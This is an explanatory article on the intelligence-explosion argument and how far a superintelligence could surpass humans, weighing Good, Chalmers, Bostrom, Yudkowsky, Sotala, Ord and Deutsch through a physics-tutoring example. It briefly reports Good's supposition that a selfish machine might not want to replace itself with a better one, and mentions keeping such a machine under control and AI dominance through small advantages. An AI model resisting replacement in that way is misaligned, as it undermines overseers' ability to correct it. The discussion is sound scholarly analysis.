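# Intelligence explosion and "godlike intelligence": how far a superintelligence could surpass humans

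## What the claim of a godlike intelligence says

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one yet. Some writers expect that AI systems that improve AI systems would end up so far above human ability in every field that they call the result "godlike". Others doubt it. The question of whether a superintelligence could teach an ordinary adult physics far faster than the best human teacher illustrates much of the disagreement.

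Those who say yes argue that teaching is an intellectual skill, so a mind that surpasses people at every intellectual skill would also be a better teacher. Sceptics answer that the pupil is still an ordinary adult who has to work through the problems, forgets many of them and needs further lessons, and that a better teacher changes little of that. Both sides assume that the superintelligence exists. The best-known argument that it would come to exist, and would surpass human ability by a growing margin, dates from the 1960s.

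### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that most writers date to 1965 and some catalogues to 1966. An "ultraintelligent" machine, in his usage, is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The central passage is only a few sentences long. In numbered form it comes to this:

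1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. *(Left implicit.)* Each better machine could design a better one in its turn, again and again.
5. So, once people have built the first one, there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

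Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this proviso, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. The process in step 4 is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which that progress speeds up and AI far surpasses human ability.

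Steps 1 to 3 are enough to establish one round of improvement. People designed the first machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself. But Good's definition compares machines only with people, so it leaves open whether the second machine will be a better designer than the first. If it isn't, there may be no better third machine.

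Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt this missing step as a mathematical induction. The first AI system that is more intelligent than its creator surpasses that creator by some amount, δ. If every system in the series creates a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers places as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The induction works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising place for an opponent to attack.

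The thesis could fail in several ways. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in one generation, followed by 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, these gains total about 21%. A steady 10% gain per generation would pass a hundredfold increase in the 49th generation. The same initial 10% gain is therefore compatible with both a modest improvement and an explosion, and economists have since built growth models to study which is likelier. Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one family of systems over perhaps a hundred generations, not for all possible machines or indefinitely.

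The machines must also use the ability they have. Good (1962) remarked in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers counts such disinclination among the "defeaters", along with disasters and deliberate prevention, and concludes that superintelligence will come unless a defeater prevents it.

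The 1962 essay also describes more concretely how the process would begin. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and in the later article he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but neither prediction came true. In late 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research under human direction. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that forthcoming models could automate that research. Bostrom, quoted in August in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, though in systems that cannot learn continually.

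### Superintelligence and its three forms

Bostrom's earlier definition is more explicit about what it covers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people in nearly all fields, and he counted wisdom and social skills among them as well as creativity in science. Social skills matter for the physics lesson because a machine that knew all of physics but couldn't tell when its pupil was lost would not meet the definition. He also excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than one person at many others. The scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example.

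Others set the threshold differently. In a petition, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets it at a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, said that a cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people together would certainly count. Wang warns of a machine "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

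A figure like 1,000 means little until someone says what it measures. Chalmers similarly notes that if Good's argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. It is safer to talk about a capability gap, the difference between what a superintelligence and the best humans can do at a named task, on a named measure. For the physics lesson, the measure might be the hours an adult needs to pass a given examination. A 1,000-fold gap on that measure is a much stranger claim than "1,000 times smarter", because it would cut a year of study to less than nine hours.

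In the 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but much faster. His example, reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a whole brain emulation (a working simulation of a human brain) running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

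A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. In an early example, Good's 1962 essay imagined machines that communicate so closely that they act as one. They would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to use what he called "the slow medium of speech". He supposed that the first two machines, one American and one Russian, would meet at a summit conference and decide to join up.

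Quality superintelligence is harder to picture because it means a better kind of thinking, which need not be faster or involve more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains it by comparing humans with other animals. An animal could not do algebra even if it had more time or the help of a thousand others like it. *Scientific American* uses Albert Einstein as the example among people.

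The three forms suit different tasks. The reading-group notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. Bostrom calls the range of tasks a form handles well its direct reach. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others.

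The difference in direct reach is large for a tutor. A tutor that runs ten thousand times faster than its pupil would experience the minute the pupil spends on a question as nearly a week. It could use that time to prepare an excellent next sentence, but the pupil would still need the minute. A collective could compare the mistakes of a million pupils at once, and a tutor of higher quality might find an explanation that no physicist has thought of. Whether either would shorten the course by much depends on what takes up the pupil's time.

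### Height, speed and effect

People who take the prospect of "godlike" AI seriously and people who criticize the idea both use the word, but neither side has fixed its meaning. Ian Hogarth, an investor with stakes in more than 50 AI startups, takes the prospect seriously and wants the companies to slow down. He chose the phrase "God-like AI" because he thought that AGI, the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, did not capture the enormity of the technology. Futurism reported that he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. This definition covers the machine's independence and its effects, but apart from the word "superintelligent" it does not indicate how far the machine would surpass humans. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) uses the same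 word to criticize the technology industry, rejecting a story in which a god-like machine is inevitable and only its makers, the industry's "prophets", can keep humanity safe from it.

Used this way, the word conflates three questions. Height is how far above human ability a machine could go. Speed is how soon it would get there once recursive self-improvement starts, not how fast the machine thinks. Effect is what that ability would achieve in a given field, such as medicine, war or physics teaching. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and sceptic, separates the three in a list on The Technium of the assumptions behind superhuman AI. One assumption is that AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate, another is that intelligence can grow without limit, and another concerns what an exploding superintelligence could do.

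Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling at the level of gifted humans. People who agree with him on this have differed enormously about how fast machine intelligence would grow. In 2010, Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each of the two steps beyond it, and he called these figures conservative. He cites a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that predicted a singularity, another name for the explosion, by 2021. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. If machines do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series adds up to four years. He later withdrew the estimate, though speed was still the main subject of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Chalmers treats this speed explosion as logically independent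 of the intelligence explosion, and he adds that physical limits would keep both finite.

The physics lesson concerns effect, and it shows how someone can accept one claim about superintelligence and reject another. Suppose, using invented figures, that an adult needs 400 hours to learn a course in mechanics from an excellent human tutor, and that 300 of those hours are practice the pupil must do himself. A perfect teacher could then cut the course to 300 hours at best. Someone who believes those figures can grant that a superintelligence will arrive next year and understand mechanics better than any physicist ever has, and still deny that it would teach the subject far faster. The 300 hours are a ceiling, a level of performance that more intelligence in the teacher would not raise. An advocate would have to dispute the figures, perhaps by arguing that most of the practice is waste that a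 good enough teacher would remove. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about human learning that is not among Good's premises.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) suggests that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, more of it should speed up nearly everything. But according to an editorial note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress. Chalmers leaves the question open for each field. He argues that a capacity that does not amplify itself will explode only to the extent that it is correlated with one that does. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy,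 and does not discuss the capacity to teach.

### Two senses of transfer

The sceptical case about a superintelligence's effect rests on the idea that skill transfers slowly, in either of two senses. In transfer between minds, a teacher, human or machine, passes a skill to a learner. In transfer across domains, a skill learned in one field helps in another. Practice in algebra makes a student better at physics, for example, but practice in chess does not make anyone a better general.

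The physics lesson needs two kinds of transfer. Recursive self-improvement makes a machine better at designing AI systems, and the pupil benefits only if that gain carries over to physics and teaching, which is transfer across domains. The machine must then get the physics into the adult's head, which is transfer between minds. Chalmers cautions about the first kind, noting that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in artificial systems. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, go further and deny that there is any "single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They say current AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

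The sceptic needs both limits, because an advocate could easily get around either one alone. If skills carried over poorly between fields but passed readily from teacher to pupil, developers could train one machine directly on both physics and teaching, using as much data and practice as that took, and it would teach physics well. If skills carried over easily between fields but passed slowly to human learners, the machine could do the physics itself instead of teaching it. With both limits in place, extending superhuman skill to each new field takes a lot of data and practice, and people are slow to learn from the machine.

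Neither limit may bind machines as it binds people. Good already expected machines to exchange knowledge far more quickly than committees do, and *Superintelligence 5* lists two similar advantages that Bostrom attributes to digital minds: developers could copy them at will, and some kinds could share memories. A copy of a digital physicist would already know what the original knew. The limit on transfer between minds therefore applies fully only when the learner is human. In recursive self-improvement, machines build machines, so a sceptic who uses this limit to argue against it has to show that copying loses something important.

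## The case for a very large gap

Later advocates have argued for Good's view that machines would not stop at the level of gifted humans. They mostly argue that human intelligence is low in the range of what is possible, so a machine that passed it would still have a lot of room to improve.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky describes a scale of intelligence that he often draws in lectures. In everyday life the scale seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. When he extends it to include mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, far above the chimpanzee, and the scale continues well above them both.

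Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to what he calls "engine tweaks". Both brains differ far more in design from a chimpanzee's. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart, and that humanity's descendants may not see much of a difference either. On this view, picturing a superintelligence as a somewhat better Einstein underestimates how far intelligence can extend beyond the human range.

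The essay also argues that even Einstein's brain was badly suited to physics. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting deer and arguing over who deserves more of the meat. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes most people's full concentration. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day could have 5,760 in a month. No scientist gets anywhere near that. The figure is only suggestive, though, because physicists often have to wait for experiments as well as ideas.

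### Barely clever enough for civilisation

Evolution supplies another reason for placing humans low. On the forum LessWrong, a user called DragonGod asked whether a machine could think thoughts that no human could ever understand. One commenter replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People today have essentially the same mental abilities as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago.
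2. Humans built civilisations within that period, which is almost immediately by the standards of evolution.
3. Slightly less intelligent hominids lived for millions of years and never built one.
4. So humans are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation.

The commenter compares humanity to the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach with primitive lungs. That amphibian was the best air-breather because it had no competition, and later animals became immensely better at living on land.

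A reader of Overcoming Bias makes the same argument but adds that humans should be slightly above the minimum, because once brains were good enough for people to pass on what they had learned, culture could improve much faster than brains did. This weakens step 2 somewhat. Yudkowsky's essay puts the age of modern humans at about 100,000 years, and the first cities are only five or six thousand years old. If brains were much the same throughout, people who were clever enough for civilisation went without it for most of that time. They may have lacked accumulated knowledge, farming, or enough willingness to cooperate, which another commenter in DragonGod's discussion suggests chimpanzees lack. The arrival of cities is therefore a poor guide to exactly when brains crossed the threshold. But the broad claim still holds, because 100,000 years is short compared with the six or seven million since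 humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

The argument can't locate the top of the range. The first amphibian would still have been the first animal on the beach if its lungs had happened to be close to the best that biology allows. Being near the minimum means that humans' lead over every other species on Earth is no reason to think they are near the maximum, but it doesn't show how far away the maximum is. One reply in DragonGod's discussion accepts that humans may be the dumbest universal learners, but argues that a cleverer mind would differ from them only in degree because they are still universal learners.

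Human evolution gives some indication of how hard further gains would be. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reports two inferences that Yudkowsky drew from it. The first is that a large gain in ability does not always need an exponential increase in hardware, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The second is that evolution must also have found better ways of organising the brain. Brain size responds quickly to natural selection, so if size were enough, going from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence would probably have taken much less time. Nobody knows how many more improvements in organisation remain to be found.

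### Room above the brain

Physics provides more direct evidence that intelligence could exceed the human level. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare brains with computers. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor could switch ten million times each time a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that a machine needs a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one firing. The machine would still be 10,000 times faster than a brain.

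They regard the allowance of a thousand as very generous, but it covers only how a spike carries information and leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series. The answer depends heavily on this guess, because with a million steps in series the same arithmetic would make the machine only ten times faster. The estimate also concerns what physics permits on hardware that existed in 2025, and it assumes someone has worked out which computations to run.

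Signals travel faster in machines too. The fastest nerve fibres conduct at roughly 100 metres per second, and light in an optical fibre travels about two million times as fast. The parts of a brain must be close together to work together quickly, but a machine could spread its parts across a building and still exchange signals sooner than a brain does. A brain must also fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A large data centre can draw more than ten million times as much power, though this doesn't show that it does more thinking per watt.

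Bostrom lists copying and shared memories among the advantages of machines, and *If Anyone Builds It* adds that machines would need no sleep or food. A commenter in DragonGod's discussion points to breadth as another advantage. He can program and do linear algebra but knows almost nothing about chemistry, law or rocket science, and he can work on only one task at a time. An AI could in principle be good at all of these, combine them in ways no single expert could, and work on millions of tasks in parallel.

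Yudkowsky and Soares think that a strong advantage on even one or two of these dimensions might be decisive. They point out that groups of humans have repeatedly used small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors. The example shows that a small difference in knowledge and equipment can produce a large difference in power. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a difference in intelligence because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, the Spaniards and the people they conquered had the same kind of brain.

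### How a machine could be a better expert

Speed and copying let a mind do more of the same thinking, but Sotala asks how much better the thinking itself could become. He starts from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He takes this to mean that an intelligent agent can learn, from a small amount of data, to predict which actions will best further its goals. On this view, how far a machine could surpass people depends on how much better it could be at learning to predict.

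He divides human expertise into two parts, one of which is pattern recognition. With practice, experts build mental representations that let them see at once what matters in a situation and what to do about it. The psychologist Gary Klein gives the example of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too quiet, and much hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor then collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but he had noticed that this fire didn't match the kitchen fires he knew.

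The other part is mental simulation, which experts need when a situation is unfamiliar. Given more time, the lieutenant might have worked out that a fire in the basement would explain the heat and the silence. Klein found that people's simulations usually involve no more than about three causal factors and six steps, and he suspects working memory sets the limit.

Sotala thinks a machine could improve on both parts. It could use more data than a person can and notice features that people miss. In mathematics, for example, theorem provers at the time he wrote could often identify which steps were valid but not which were worth taking. He suggests that a learning system with a large enough library of worked proofs might acquire a superhuman intuition for which steps to take. He also concedes that an expert already uses the smallest set of cues that leads to the right decision, and that a machine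 gains nothing from more data than the decision requires. Where experts already choose correctly, a machine can decide faster but not more accurately.

The possible gain from simulation looks larger. When Sotala wrote, computer models already handled thousands or tens of thousands of variables, though combining different kinds of models in one simulation would take much more memory and computing power. A machine could also investigate several parts of a question at once and share what it found, while members of a human team have to read much of the same material and then explain themselves in writing.

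Sotala's evidence that such gains would matter comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It scored forecasters on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. After the first year, the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. After the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on the contest, so Sotala infers that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. If a few more factors can triple the useful range of a forecast, a machine that handles hundreds might do far better.

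That last step goes well beyond the data, which compare people with other people. The scores also leave little room for improvement on the contest's questions, because 0.07 is already close to the perfect score of 0. A machine would have to show its advantage on harder questions or longer horizons. Human forecasts of geopolitical events fall towards chance three to five years out, which may be due partly to human limits and partly to the unpredictability of the events themselves. Critics whom Sotala cites argue that prediction becomes exponentially harder the further ahead one looks, as it does with the weather, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that their existence doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them.

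### The argument about teaching

Sotala's two-part account also applies to the physics lesson. An experienced tutor recognises a wrong answer as a typical mistake, such as confusing mass with weight, and imagines how the pupil would react to different explanations. A superintelligence could do both far better. It could draw on the mistakes of other pupils, build an exact model of this one, and test a thousand explanations, old and new, on the model before speaking. It would never lose patience, even if the pupil made the same mistake twenty times.

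An advocate can also use this account to challenge the invented figures, in which a 400-hour course can't be cut below 300 hours because the pupil needs that much practice. Drawing on research on expert performance, Sotala stresses that practice builds skill only when the learner gets feedback. Without it, people may repeat the same mistakes while believing that they are improving. If the pupil spends half of the 300 hours on problems that are too easy, or on errors that nobody corrects, a tutor that always set the right next problem could save 150 hours. Trials of tutoring give some idea of how large such savings are with human teachers.

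But a tutor needs feedback too. Sotala cites a survey by the psychologist James Shanteau that sorts professions by how well experienced practitioners perform. Chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters do well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers do badly, largely because their work gives them little clear feedback. Teachers are in neither group. A tutor learns within seconds whether a pupil has solved a problem, but has to wait weeks to learn whether the pupil still can. A machine with millions of pupils could collect many of these delayed results at once, but it could not get any of them sooner. It would also need data to build its exact model of each pupil. People reveal what they have misunderstood mostly through their answers, and a beginner may give only a few dozen an hour.

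### What the scale measures

Yudkowsky's diagram adds distances between levels of intelligence to the ranking used in these arguments. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it at the 2006 Singularity Summit and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the objection to a cultural gap, because he himself had read science fiction since childhood and expected to find a planet-sized computer at that end of the scale. He admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

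Hofstadter's objection deserves a better answer, and readers of Overcoming Bias pressed for one. One asked whether Einstein was 20% smarter than him, three times smarter or ten times smarter, and said any of these could be correct on some scale. Anna Salamon said the diagram might show how much design work a mind requires, in which case the distance from chimpanzee to human is immensely larger than any distance between humans, because evolution took so much longer to cover it. If it instead shows what a mind can accomplish, the spacing is less obvious, especially when people compare raw amounts of technological innovation instead of their logarithms.

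Yudkowsky accepted the distinction and agreed that his spacing was less obvious on the second scale, although he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought. He pointed out that anyone can exaggerate Einstein's lead by choosing a measure such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He also said he did not want to measure accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins spends his life in an asylum while the other does physics, only the second achieves anything, but both are equally intelligent.

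This reply is fair if the subject is intelligence in the abstract, but a capability gap is always a gap at some task, and its size depends on the task. In object recognition, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein are close together. In conversation, the two men are close together and the chimpanzee is far behind. In theoretical physics, the chimpanzee and the village idiot both score about zero, and Einstein is far ahead. The diagram shows the spacing for a task like conversation, but a forecast of what a superintelligence would do for physics needs the spacing for physics.

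Hofstadter's placement doesn't refute the case for a very large gap, because either way of drawing the scale supports part of it. If Einstein is close to the village idiot, the human range is a small part of the whole scale. If he is far away, a few "engine tweaks" produced an enormous difference in performance, and further tweaks might do the same. But it would be a mistake to use a scale of design to estimate how much room there is above humans, and a scale of accomplishment to estimate what that room is worth, without showing how one translates into the other.

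Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even people who think intelligence is real and important do not agree on what it is. The formal version of Legg and Hutter's definition scores an agent by the reward it can earn across all possible environments, but nobody can compute that score exactly. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently, so a measure should divide capability by the data, computing power and built-in knowledge that went into it. A machine that needed a million worked examples to match a good student on a test of capability would score far below the student on Chollet's measure.

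### Chess on three scales

Ord's second problem is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds by intelligence, someone would still have to decide what numbers to put on the ranking. Chess shows why this is hard, even though it has one of the best measures of any skill.

According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the program Stockfish had an Elo rating of 3545 in late 2023, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, had 2839. Elo ratings predict results. A player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher has an expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, of

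1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Here *d* is 706, so the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.7%, which is something like three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs, but nobody doubts that the program is stronger.

Elo, however, is a logarithm. Ord explains that the more basic quantity is a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. Each 400 points of Elo multiplies the strength by ten. Suppose that a program improved by 400 points per decade from Stockfish's 2023 rating, while Carlsen stayed where he was:

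| | Program's Elo rating | Strength relative to Carlsen | Carlsen's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3545 | 58 | 1.7% |
| After 10 years | 3945 | 580 | 0.17% |
| After 20 years | 4345 | 5,800 | 0.017% |

The rating rises linearly, while relative strength rises exponentially. Carlsen's results hardly change, because he was already losing nearly every game. Ord argues that researchers who describe progress in chess programs as merely linear could equally well call it exponential, and that it isn't clear either description is right. For "godlike" intelligence, the third column matters as much as the other two, because a program could truthfully be called a hundred times stronger even though its human opponents would notice almost no difference.

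A measure can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, that time becomes infinite, but its accuracy only rises to 100%. A physics tutor that made one error per million explanations would be a thousand times better by the first measure than a tutor that made one per thousand, but its accuracy would be 99.9999% instead of 99.9%. A pupil who heard 5,000 explanations would be spared about five errors.

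### From chess to other fields

Advocates have also treated chess as a sign of what will happen in other fields. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that people once expected expert chess to require abstract concepts, flexible planning and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. He was tempted to speculate that general reasoning, or some key ability in programming, might also be achieved with a similarly simple algorithm. If so, machines could soon surpass people in those fields by as much as they have in chess.

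Understanding AI objects that chess is a special case. Its rules are simple and both players see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. The article argues that knowledge matters at least as much in most other work. It imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her superhuman understanding, because they would contain little she didn't already know. To go further she would have to discover something, and discovery often takes trial and error. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament.

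The textbook example shows that reading more eventually stops helping. It doesn't show that more intelligence would stop helping, since a better physicist might find something in the same 20 books that everyone else had missed. Bostrom made a related reply when the article's author raised the problem of trial and error. He said a cleverer designer would search a larger space of designs and choose one that would work despite any remaining uncertainty, like a Lego brick that clicks into place without any measuring. This is plausible where good theory already exists and many designs would work. It helps less where the answer depends on a fact that nobody has observed, such as how a new drug affects people over ten years.

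Introductory mechanics has been in textbooks for generations. A superintelligence might understand it more deeply than any physicist, just as Stockfish surpasses Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet have almost no use for that extra depth when teaching a beginner why a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same rate.

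## The case that the gap is bounded

Someone can accept that machines will surpass people and still deny that the gap will grow very large. Sceptics have two independent arguments for this, one about minds and one about tasks. The first is that if people can already understand anything that can be understood, a machine could only understand it faster or with more memory. The second is that some tasks leave so little room above a good human performance that even a perfect mind would hardly do better.

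### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues for universality, the thesis that human minds can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human understanding, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

A forum discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reprints Deutsch's reply, in which he considers two possibilities. If human brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no automation could supply, then part of the world has no explanation that people could ever grasp. He regards that idea as an appeal to the supernatural, and writes that anyone willing to believe in a realm that only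 superhumans can explain might as well have kept the myth of Persephone.

In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he argues that the brain can run any program given enough time and memory, so every hardware limit comes down to one of those two. He adds that people could use whatever technology made a machine faster to speed up their own thinking. He also rejects the idea that some kinds of thought need special hardware. Even if love or mathematical insight depended on a particular part of the brain, he says, that part could only exchange electrical and chemical signals with its neighbours, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job.

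The half of the dilemma about qualitative limits is weaker. Rees suggested that some things are inexplicable to humans, but it doesn't follow that they are inexplicable to everyone. A chimpanzee could use the same reasoning to conclude that nothing is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch would presumably reply that a chimpanzee able to reason like that would already be a universal explainer. The argument depends on his belief that the ability to explain arrived in humans in a single jump, with no higher level for a machine to reach. But he calls it a guess that every AI would be a person in this sense, and he only tentatively assumes that there are no further levels. One participant in the forum discussion points out that this would be hard to check, because a human can't think of an example of something no human can think of.

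Another forum post, *Are Human Brains Universal?*, argues for universality by pointing out that humans have built aircraft, rockets and long-distance communications, which no chimpanzee civilisation could do. The author can't think of anything similarly useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation couldn't, even given the lifetime of the universe. This is some evidence, but a chimpanzee couldn't have thought of heavier-than-air flight either. The claim is also about what civilisation as a whole could do, given far more time than any individual has.

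More than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't reliably total a bank deposit slip. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked Deutsch whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, short of brain damage, the obstacle is software, meaning that they would have to learn a great deal of unfamiliar culture and want to learn it. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait that the twins share and researchers haven't measured.

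That explanation is strained, but universality doesn't depend on it. An IQ test measures what people can do in an hour or two, while Deutsch's thesis is about what they could ever come to understand. But if two people whose abilities differ so much are both universal explainers, a person and a superintelligence could both be universal explainers and differ far more. The thesis therefore allows an enormous gap on any measure that includes time.

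### Running a program and understanding it

Readers sometimes confuse universality with the weaker fact that a person can run any computer program by hand. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives this fact as the reason some experts consider human-level intelligence special. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate exactly what a Turing machine, an idealised computer, could calculate, including anything a superintelligent program computes.

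An ordinary computer can do a billion simple steps in about a second. At one step a second without sleep, the clerk would need about 32 years to do the same number, and about 114,000 years to match an hour of the computer's work.

After all that time, the clerk might still not understand the result. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could work out a huge value of the Ackermann function, whose outputs grow extraordinarily fast, but couldn't say anything about what the answer meant. Another thinks he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why he was doing them or how they related to anything else. Similarly, in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a man who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese can produce good answers without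 knowing what any of them mean.

In an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, Deutsch (2019) argues that understanding what someone else is doing requires creative guesses and a way of correcting them. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, can choose between guesses or adjust them, but it can't produce new ones. On his view, people are universal because they can keep producing and criticising explanations. This claim goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which shows only that a computer could run whatever process does the explaining, if that process is itself a computation.

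### When a difference in speed becomes a difference in kind

Deutsch argues that a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed and memory. The usual reply is that, even if he is right, a big enough difference of this sort is, in practice, a difference in kind. Yampolskiy gives the example of the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech. A faster version could do it, even though both chips can eventually run the same programs.

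Memory can matter in the same way. If Klein is right that people's mental simulations rarely hold more than three causal factors, someone could write down an explanation with 40 interacting parts but be unable to consider them all at once. *Are Human Brains Universal?* concedes that a machine with a larger working memory might learn abstractions that don't fit in a human brain, and so reach insights that people wouldn't find in any reasonable time.

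Deutsch's remedy would be to add memory to the brain. A participant in the discussion of his book agrees that a person with seamless brain extensions might come to understand anything, but adds that this future self couldn't explain it to the present one. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that as someone kept adding hardware, the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking, until the biological brain was superfluous. Augmentation would preserve human universality by turning people into something like the superintelligence, but it wouldn't help an adult who wanted to learn physics with the brain he already had.

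Hutter also separates two kinds of explosion that are easy to confuse. A speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He explains the difference by imagining an agent and its environment:

- If both speed up equally, nothing changes between them. Simulated people in a simulated world wouldn't notice, except that the outside world would seem to slow down.
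- If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations. Its decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to how much it can do with the same information.
- If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information per decision and less time to think about it.

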